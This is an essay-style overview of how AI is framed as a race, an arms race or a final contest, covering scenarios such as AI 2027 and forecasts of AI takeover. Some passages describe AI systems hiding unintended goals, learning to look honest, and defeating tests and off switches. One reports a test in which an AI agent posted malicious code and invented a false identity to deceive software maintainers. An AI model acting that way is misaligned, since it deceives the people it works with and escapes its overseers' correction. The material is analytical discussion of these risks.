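# Gendered and military framings of transformative AI in public discourse

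## What a frame is and how it can direct attention

Gendered and military framings of transformative AI describe advanced artificial intelligence using ideas about war, or about men and women. Politicians and company executives speak of a race that their side has to win. Some strategists compare AI with nuclear weapons. Some researchers warn of a rival that could take power from humanity, while other writers picture AI as a servant, or as a mother who would look after people weaker than herself. Critics reply that these descriptions mostly reveal the speakers' own habits of mind, and that they draw attention to some dangers and away from others. The first criticism is about accuracy and the second is about influence, and either can be true without the other.

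### What the descriptions are about

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Such a system could be transformative without resembling a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if everyone survived it.

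Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Loss of control need not end in extinction, and the outcomes listed in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) include humanity surviving at the margins.

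According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people could lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it, and much of the writing on the subject never defines control. The choice of term matters for framing because "takeover", unlike "loss of control", implies an opponent.

### Frames, facts, metaphors and narratives

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) described how a speaker selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and sometimes all four. The aspects left out can matter as much as those included. In Entman's example, American journalists covering foreign news during the Cold War treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, judged the rebels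 to be atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

A frame is different from a factual claim, because two true descriptions of the same outcomes can lead people to make different choices. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, subjects chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given that description, 72% of subjects chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 deaths, 22% chose it.

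Frames rest on factual claims. Calling something a race assumes that there are at least two competitors, that they want roughly the same thing, and that arriving early is an advantage. Anyone can check these assumptions, and if one of them is false, the word "race" is misleading.

A metaphor describes one thing as a different thing that shares some feature with it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 such comparisons and listed the policies each tends to suggest. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for or what side effects it has. Calling AI a slave suggests that humans fully own and direct it and owe it no standing, while describing it as the new electricity raises questions about access and who gains. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong,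 only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too generous, since his own list of dangers includes comparisons that credit a technology with characteristics it does not have.

Some metaphors, such as "thinking machine", are so familiar that people stop noticing them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this one still shapes what people expect, but it does not call for banning every mental term. Such terms are useful in research. "Reward" and "learning" moved from behavioural psychology into computer science and then back into neuroscience, where they helped to explain what dopamine neurons do. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) identifies a problem that begins when the same vocabulary moves from a narrow research setting into public debate. Metaphor is only one tool for framing, and a statement such as "400 people will die" frames an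 outcome without it.

A narrative is larger than a frame because it arranges events in time, with characters and an ending. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, treats frames as building blocks that people combine. An entrepreneur can combine talk of graphics chips with talk of a fourth industrial revolution, while a critic can combine it with fear of uncontrolled AI or environmental damage. The final contest, in which one struggle over AI settles the future for good, is a narrative, and "race" is one of the frames people use to build it.

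### One announcement, described three ways

In a hypothetical announcement, a laboratory says it has started training a model it expects to be more capable than any existing system, and that the training will take four months.

A newspaper could report that an AI laboratory has moved ahead of foreign competitors who will not wait for it, that the laboratory has begun to build a system whose behaviour nobody can yet guarantee, or that schools, hospitals and small firms will soon depend on a model that one company will own.

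| Description | Problem | Who should act | Remedy | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A rival may get there first | National governments and leading laboratories | More chips and electricity, faster permits, export controls | Whether the system is safe for anyone to have |
| Hazard | The system may do harm or escape correction | Safety regulators and independent testers | Tests, limits on training, a halt | What delay costs, and what rivals do meanwhile |
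| Public infrastructure | A service that everyone needs has one private owner | Legislators, utility regulators, public investors | Rights of access, price oversight, public ownership | Dangers that grow as access widens |

All three reports could be accurate about the same four months. Their remedies still conflict, because a government cannot both speed up the permits and halt the training. Speakers also combine the descriptions. For example, "This technology is dangerous, so our side must have it first" takes its problem from the hazard description and its remedy from the race description.

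Similar versions of all three appear in real debates. In Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, people who call AI a critical strategic asset draw attention to geopolitics and development races between states, while those who call it a driver of catastrophic risk raise the question of whether to pause. The infrastructure version resembles the argument that data are a public utility, which leads its supporters to ask for public investment and new institutions such as data trusts.

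### Gendered framing

Gendered framing uses ideas of masculinity or femininity to portray people, machines or arguments as strong, weak, rational or caring. A columnist might add to the race report that the laboratory's critics are hysterical, or that real men do not stop halfway. The facts about the training run would stay the same, but readers may rank the people arguing about it differently.

People assigned genders to things long before AI. In *The Science Question in Feminism*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1986) pointed out that people have given genders to hurricanes, mountains, ships and nations. Philosophers call this gender symbolism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* defines as metaphorically ascribing gendered ideas to animals and inanimate objects. Martin and Slepian suggest treating gender as a verb, a mental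 process by which people divide human and non-human things into masculine and feminine. Harding distinguished gender symbolism from the division of labour between men and women and from individual identity. McCall (1992) recounts in *Does Gender Fit?* that Joan Scott separately proposed a similar division.

In arguments about AI, people often conflate the sex of the speakers, the attitudes of men and women, and the associations of the words. These need a similar separation because each requires its own kind of evidence.

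Of the AI professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, 77% were men, excluding three who declined to answer. This percentage does not show whether those men worry about AI more or less than women do. Finding that out would require a survey of both men and women, and a difference in their levels of worry would not show that either group uses masculine vocabulary.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) compared human ratings of how concrete or abstract about 100,000 English words and phrases are with the gender associations of those terms in 12 language models. The more abstract terms leaned masculine in all 12 models. On a scale where 5 is most concrete, the most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The effect is small. The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness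 was −0.174, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. For single words alone, the average correlation was half as large, and it was slightly reversed in one model. The effect also concerns vocabulary rather than the writer's gender, so a woman who writes about risk in abstract terms uses words with the same associations as a man who does.

Styles of reasoning carry such associations too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people label deductive, analytic and quantitative thinking masculine, and intuitive, holistic and qualitative thinking feminine, whether or not men and women actually think differently. So an argument can sound masculine even when a woman makes it to an audience of women. In *Wars, Wimps, and Women*, a study of gender in talk about national security, Carol Cohn concluded that masculinity does not sufficiently explain why men think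 about war as they do, but that gender still shapes how people discuss it.

### Four routes from description to decision

Entman stressed that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, since people bring their own ideas. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues said he would "switch off completely" at words like "catastrophic". If frames do matter for AI, they could do so in at least four ways.

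Frames could affect which risks people notice. Officials have limited time and are less likely to spend it on a danger that nobody has drawn attention to. Maas cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which might turn policymakers toward future threats. Vivid descriptions of harm help only sometimes. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained from dwelling on the injuries, but the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". The way people discuss a risk can also hide it from everyone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the concern that existential safety could become a party-political matter, as climate change has, which would lower the quality of discussion.

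Frames may also limit which remedies seem possible. Before the 1991 Gulf War, by Entman's account, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or impose sanctions first and probably go to war later. Hardly any prominent figures proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. As a result, few people came to support it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. This strong effect came from near-total silence about the alternative. The effect looks weaker where people can easily think of other remedies. In an experiment that Maas describes, most readers favored law and order whether crime was described as a "beast" or a "virus", though the "virus" group put more weight on measures like those used in public health.

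The choice of frame also affects who counts as an expert. Framing AI as a race favours strategists, framing it as a hazard favours safety engineers, and framing it as a utility favours regulators who know about prices. For over a decade the American military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas connects this with the military's larger role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. In the Soviet Union, campaigners attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", philosophers rejected the comparison of man with machine, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Work on computers themselves still went ahead because the state and the army wanted them.

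Gender and vocabulary can both affect whom and what people take seriously. In some settings, people interrupt or ignore women, or refuse to accept them as experts, and a method with masculine associations may gain undeserved prestige. Entman notes that once a term has become standard, a speaker who uses a different one risks seeming less credible or going unheard.

A frame can also change how rivals behave. When a laboratory tells its investors it is in a race, its competitors learn that it does not intend to wait. They may speed up in response, which would make the description more accurate than it was at first. Governments may react similarly when officials present AI as a threat to national survival, a move that security scholars call securitisation.

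Even a warning can have this effect. Anthis and colleagues describe how "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may be shortened, as people repeat it, to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. As an example, they cite OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start the company. Yudkowsky is one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down. They present this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure its effect. Altman's recollection matters more than most founders' would, but a single recollection is weak evidence for a general pattern.

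### Where a description comes from and whether it is true

Inferring that a frame is false from where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, a chip manufacturer might pay for advertisements announcing that the country is in an AI race. The manufacturer profits if the government believes them, which is a good reason to give them little weight and look for evidence from somebody else. But whether there is a race depends on whether the rivals are reacting to one another, and the manufacturer's motives cannot settle that. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory whose founders warn of extinction and gain importance from the warning, and to a man who grew up on war films and imagines AI as an enemy.

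Even some strong critics of masculine habits of thought have followed this rule. Harding argued that existing science is androcentric, or centred on men's interests and outlook, but she still wanted to describe and explain the natural world: "I am seeking an end to androcentrism, not to systematic inquiry." The rule applies to everyone. A description of AI as a caring mother does not become accurate because its author has nothing to sell, or because women have had too little say in the debate.

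A frame's origins are still worth knowing. If everyone who studies a question has the same employer or training, there may be claims that none of them has thought to test. The frame's history can help researchers find those claims, but the claims then have to be tested.

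## History as a final contest

The story that AI will bring the last contest of history has five parts: a deadline only a few years away, one decisive event, a single winner, a result that nobody can reverse, and a few people who see it coming while everyone else carries on as usual. Much writing about AI contains only some of these parts. For example, an economist might predict that AI will replace most office work within five years without describing any contest. A general who wants better drones than the enemy does describe a contest, but others could follow it.

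People describe two different final contests. In one, states compete to build superintelligence first, and the losers have to live under the winner's rules. In the other, humanity has to stop AI systems from taking power for themselves. As with the race and hazard descriptions, the first is a reason to hurry and the second a reason to slow down. If the danger is AI itself, rival governments face it too and may be willing to cooperate. Many texts describe both contests, and readers can easily shift from one to the other.

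### The last invention and the single winner

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, described the decisive event in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

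I. J. Good opened his 1965 article by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. His claim did not involve a rival. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good later suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

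In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how the contest could have a winner. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough to let it dominate all rivals. It could then choose whether to use that advantage to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom thought an AI system in a similar position might show less restraint, since it might lack the doubts and internal disagreements that hold back human governments.

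Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends largely on how quickly AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few days, the project that gets there first will probably have no close competitor. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably be near the front at once. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months or years could have either result.

In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023), who writes about military theory for Marine Corps University Press, quotes Bostrom's description of a singleton as "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". It need not be a tyrant or a machine, since a world government that ended war and pollution would qualify. Zweibelson thought that an AI singleton might free the world from war, but that it might also start a catastrophic one between those who had a singleton and those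 still trying to build theirs.

### The contest between states

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), contains all five parts. In the introduction, he estimates that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming. In the chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers could squeeze a century of military progress into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years could then decide any war, and "mere months" might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. A dictator with that lead could keep power for good, because a robotic army and police force would never mutiny.

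Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States "must win" and that hopes for a safety treaty are "fanciful". He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain by breaking the treaty. Critics describe this way of presenting AI as securitisation.

The chapter also takes the danger from the machines seriously, but treats it as a reason to want a longer lead. It argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, which it could not do with a lead of two months. This is a real argument for being ahead, though it fits awkwardly with the claim that months could be decisive. If the lead were eight months, a six-month pause would give up most of an advantage that might decide the contest, and leaders who believed the contest was final would be under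 great pressure not to pause.

Donald Trump gave a much shorter version to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to Innocent (2026), in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, he said "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". The headline's claim about dominating the world does not appear in the newspaper's quotations from Trump. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could not find an official transcript, and outlets' versions of the remarks differ in places. As reported, Trump spoke of a winner but gave no deadline and did not explain how a lead in AI would turn into control of anything else.

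Trump accepted that states are competing over AI but ridiculed the idea of a contest between humans and machines. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the president said the people who now warn that "AI is going to kill us all" had made similar predictions about the climate. Trump also announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence" from then on. If they do, winning will be harder to define, because the same name will cover both today's chatbots and systems that far exceed the best human minds.

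Trump told UN delegates that "we have to be careful", but he rejected international control and refused to "stifle growth" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had recently called for more regulation and a more measured pace. Other leaders at the assembly did not assume that somebody had to win. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, said, "We can compete, cooperate or slow down", and preferred cooperation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of "killer robots". Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres both "push people to pick a team", and that the useful question is which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

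### The contest with the machines

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) joined the two contests. Zweibelson wants a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war, a term that draws on eschatology, the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world. This philosophy is meant to let the free world win the race to AGI and survive winning it. The article opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026 and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. On 27 May 2030, the American system takes over the country's defences after insisting that only it can stop an attack by the Chinese system. The Chinese system responds within 12 hours. The two systems destroy each other and almost all advanced technology. Neither side is sure who won, and people are back to living as they did in the seventeenth century.

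The article is about winning, yet it opens with a decisive event that makes being first look worthless. Zweibelson also handles disagreement poorly. He divides people into "boomers", who deny where AI is going; "doomers", who expect an apocalypse; and "groomers", who think careful preparation could bring a paradise. By this definition, anyone who doubts that AGI is near is in denial. The article also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but a system that equals people might take years to become one that far exceeds them, and rivals could catch up in the meantime.

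Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues had published a more careful scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and by August 2027 China is only two months behind. Chinese diplomats propose arms control without success, and the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. While the two governments watch each other, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has acquired goals its makers did not intend and works to hide them.

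The scenario then splits in two. If the race continues, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner recounts in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the slowdown ending, governments step in, developers keep their systems understandable, and humanity survives, though hard political questions remain, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the alternative to extinction more critically, as "an irreversible concentration of power". So even the hopeful version ends with a small group of winners and a result nobody can undo. The team wrote the extinction ending first, then added the other to show how things could go better from roughly the same start. They described the scenario as a prediction and recommended neither ending.

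Kokotajlo and colleagues made their own recommendation in July 2026, calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would advance slowly and in the open. In the team's sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments strike such a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. By Rodriguez and Cox's account, people spend the preceding decade on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. The plan removes the near deadline, the single winner and the irreversible result from the final contest story without denying that superintelligence is possible or dangerous.

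The most prominent recent warning about AI came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

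*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. This scenario has a deadline and a result that people could not reverse, but it does not require a race between states or a single winner, since many systems could share power. Christiano's remedy is also different. He said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

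As evidence, Christiano cited a safety test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub. When the project's maintainers resisted, the agent created a false identity to persuade them that the code was reasonable. The test is good evidence that a current system will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that such systems could seize and hold a country, which would take far more than deceiving a few maintainers.

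Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, argued more generally that asking people to supervise a far more intelligent system is like asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", and that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The comparison leaves out that people design and train the system and can pause it to look inside, which no five-year-old can do with an adult. But these advantages help only as long as the tests are reliable and the off switch works, and Hinton worries that a sufficiently capable system could defeat both.

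### The comparison with religious apocalypse

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ideas like these with religious prophecy. He found the same pattern in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and in popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Both groups of writers divide the world into two opposed sides, feel out of place in it, expect a perfect new world to replace it, and promise the new world's inhabitants purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution and the growth of computing power to guarantee this outcome, where the ancient texts rely on God, and they replace resurrected bodies with minds running on computers. Geraci also argued that these promises helped the people who made them by bringing public attention, prestige and research money to robotics and AI.

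The comparison fits some of the later texts much better than others. Zweibelson deliberately borrows from theology and describes groomers as people who expect "future digital gods" to give humanity endless resources and happiness. Christiano's warning is a poor match because it has no perfect world at the end and no group of believers who will come out of it well.

Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies computing and race at the Open University, objected that Geraci had left out race. In a 2019 article in *Zygon*, Ali argued that European ideas about religion and race have been entangled since before the colonial period, and that one cannot understand apocalyptic AI through religion alone. Ali connects existential risk with "White Crisis", an anxiety about the loss of white dominance. On this account, talk of AI catastrophe is a strategy, though perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving that dominance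 while others contest it.

Writing about the contest between states offers some support for Ali's reading. Aschenbrenner writes of the "free world" against its enemies, and at one point imagines a biological weapon that could kill everybody except Han Chinese. Even so, the chapter's stated case against the Chinese Communist Party is about mass detention, censorship and surveillance, charges that people can check without knowing anything about the author's anxieties. Ali's reading is harder to apply to a takeover by machines, in which everyone loses. To support it, one would want evidence, for example, that racial anxiety predicts concern about AI, or that among equally well-informed people, those with less racial anxiety are less concerned. Interpreting texts cannot supply that evidence, but it can raise a fair question about whose losses writers have in mind when they write "humanity".

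Comparisons with religion can help explain why a story spreads and why its tellers gain authority. They also suggest which parts to check hardest, such as a suspiciously near date or a world without trade-offs. They cannot show that the story is false. Nuclear missiles exist, and accounts of nuclear war also include a sudden end, no way back and a few experts who understand the danger.

Trump made a cruder version of the same mistake at the UN when he treated warnings about AI as false because of earlier warnings about the climate. The 2018 UN report he was referring to placed a particular threshold of warming 12 years away and, as Borenstein notes, never predicted that everyone would die. Even if the report had been wrong about the climate, that would be little evidence about AI.

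A better test is whether evidence could change the forecast. Religious movements have often moved the date of the end after it passed, and Kokotajlo and colleagues moved theirs as well. The Irish Examiner reported that in January 2026 they pushed autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034. A forecast differs from a religious prediction in that it comes with other measurable claims and its date can move in either direction. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly anticipated export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. By November 2026, Christiano was giving a window for a takeover that ended well before 2034. People can check such forecasts, though that doesn't make them right.

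### The argument in four premises

Without the drama, the case that whoever builds superintelligence first will settle the future rests on four premises:

1. Feedback: AI progress feeds on itself, so that capabilities rise very quickly once AI can do AI research.
2. Decisive lead: the developer or state in front gains enough power to dominate every rival.
3. Lock-in: it can make that power permanent.
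4. Control: it controls its own system.

Good's argument is still the best case for feedback. If AI can do AI research, better AI will do it better, and there is no obvious reason for this to stop at the human level. Christiano also expects AI itself to speed up progress, as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. The main objection is that research requires experiments as well as ideas. *AI 2027* includes this limit in its scenario. When OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, they are equivalent to 15 million researchers at human speed. But the company's algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they otherwise would, because it does not have enough chips to test everything.

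A second limit is diminishing returns, which could shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year and AI makes research 100 times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. *AI 2027* suggests this might happen five to ten times before researchers ran into diminishing returns, so the burst would last between about 18 and 37 days. If everyone faces the same ceiling, the leader would reach it first, but the lead would then shrink as others caught up, even though feedback had sped up research. The leader could prevent this only by finding a new method that raises the ceiling before its rivals reach it, or by doing something irreversible during those weeks.

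Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Relatively modest advances, mostly guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, were enough to produce this result. If AI can produce a similar gap in a year or two, a country slightly behind in research could be hopelessly outmatched in war.

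But the coalition had spent years building those weapons and training people to use them. A laboratory with excellent designs but no factories has a different kind of lead. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, but admits that unknown "frictions" could slow things down. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find nearly every warhead, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. Aschenbrenner thinks swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could do this. He may be right, but a government would have to risk its cities on a system it had never used in war.

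In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also argues that security at American laboratories is so poor that China could easily steal their methods or the models themselves. If so, the lead might disappear before anyone could use it. The argument for racing therefore depends on security at least as much as on speed.

The case for lock-in starts with why dictatorships end. Dictators eventually die, and while they rule they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. AI systems could do the soldiers' work, watch every citizen for signs of dissent, and keep serving the same programme after the founder's death. Zweibelson observed in 2023 that in more than 40 centuries no empire or ideology had united all of civilisation or lasted. That record offers little reassurance, because they all had to rely on people, and AI might change that.

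A stronger objection to permanence is that a regime that depends on AI has to repair, update and eventually replace its systems. With each replacement, its goals could drift or a faction could take over. The winner may also choose not to lock anything in. Aschenbrenner hopes that a victorious America would let "radically different values flourish". If it did, voters and other countries could still change the result, and the contest would not have been final. Small Wars Journal (2026) carries a more modest claim, that the winner of the AI race could "shape the global world order", which would matter a great deal without being permanent.

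Control has the most immediate evidence on both sides. Developers choose the training, can test a system before using it and can keep it in a guarded data centre. They also have strong reason to want obedience, since a leader whose system disobeys has won nothing. But training rewards the answers that score well, and in *AI 2027* the training process can verify honesty only on a narrow range of questions, so Agent-4 learns to look honest on the rest. Hinton made a similar point in Toronto when he said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". In the British test, a real system did things its makers would not have wanted, though on a small scale, and a much more capable system would be harder to catch.

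### How the premises combine

Each premise is plausible, and many people would consider one that is 70% likely reasonable to believe. But the conclusion depends on all four. Its probability is found by multiplying the probability of strong feedback, of a decisive lead given strong feedback, of lock-in given both, and of control given all three. With 0.7 at every step, the result is 0.49 after two premises, 0.34 after three and 0.24 after four. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each probability would have to be about 0.84 or higher.

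If the first three premises hold but control fails, the AI system wins instead of a state. The contest between states then becomes the contest with machines, and the same numbers give the probability of this outcome.

| Probability of each premise, given the ones before it | A developer or state wins for good | Its AI system wins for good | No permanent winner by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 88% |
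| 0.7 | 24% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 7% | 27% |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the inputs, but they show why a vivid scenario can feel more certain than it should. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman, who also ran the disease experiment, asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them. The dates, spies and data centres in a final contest story encourage the same error.

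Multiplication can also make the result too low. The premises support one another, because fast feedback makes a decisive lead more likely, and someone who overlooks this when estimating each premise separately will get too low a number. A critic can also make almost any argument look weak by cutting it into enough steps. The table covers only one route. The takeover Christiano describes could happen with many AI systems and no leading state, and a government could slowly entrench itself with AI well short of superintelligence. So the table's 10% and 24% are not estimates of the risks of takeover and permanent tyranny, respectively.

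A 24% chance of settling the future for good would still be enormous, but it would not by itself justify racing. If haste reduced the chance of control from 0.7 to 0.5 and left the other premises unchanged, the leader's chance of winning for good would fall from 24% to 17%, and the machine's would rise from 10% to 17%. If patience raised the chance of control to 0.9, those chances would be 31% and 3%. But a country that slows down alone may lose the lead to a rival, and how much that matters depends on whether the rival is really racing and would slow down too.

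## Whether AI development is an arms race

In international relations, an arms race is a reciprocal build-up of weapons by rivals, each reacting to the other. The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a stricter definition in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI. Under this definition, the military spending of two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly equal in capability and have foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. In Wallace's figures, military spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10% and sometimes by 20 to 25%.

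Scholars disagree about what qualifies as an arms race. The classic examples are the British and German battleship programmes before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear build-ups, and in both, each side could count the other's weapons. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, points out that nobody agrees on what to count for AI, so people can choose statistics to support almost any claim about who is ahead.

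People also use "arms race" to describe other kinds of competition. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and one can ruin another without making any country less safe. A race to a finishing line ends when one competitor reaches the goal, as the race to the Moon did in 1969. In an adoption competition, both sides can get the technology, and the advantage goes to whoever uses it better. A government can restrain a commercial race between its own companies by passing a law, but it needs its rival's cooperation to end an arms race.

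### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval come closest to the definition of an arms race. In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Six years later Scharre, who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on such weapons, replied that no arms race existed. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in a 2020 defence budget of more than $700 billion, or roughly 0.7%. In October 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez that military AI was still "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, citing a share of about 1%.

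These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Wallace's test measures growth, but 0.7% is a share of the budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year, its whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%. The test could therefore miss a rapid build-up of cheap weapons, and AI weapons can be cheap. By Scharre's account, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. The spending estimates are also getting old. Chatham House (2026) puts a boom in defence technology and dual-use (civilian and military) AI first among the trends that could militarise the competition further.

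Scharre does accept that countries could fall into an "arms race in speed". Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked how America should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions but make them faster. A navy that waits for human approval before firing could lose to one that doesn't, so each side automates to keep up and neither gains an advantage. Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms have set off crashes within minutes. Nobody has the authority to suspend a war the way stock exchanges can suspend trading during a crash.

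The war in Ukraine already involves some AI arms racing in the ordinary sense, since two enemies are building weapons in response to each other. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026), a Lawfare article by two law professors, reports that both armies use drones able to find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, though Scharre says that most drones there are still remotely controlled. It is less clear whether the United States and China are doing the same in peacetime, and the available spending figures can't settle the question. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* sensibly divides the single "AI arms race" into several overlapping competitions, in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare.

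### Training frontier models

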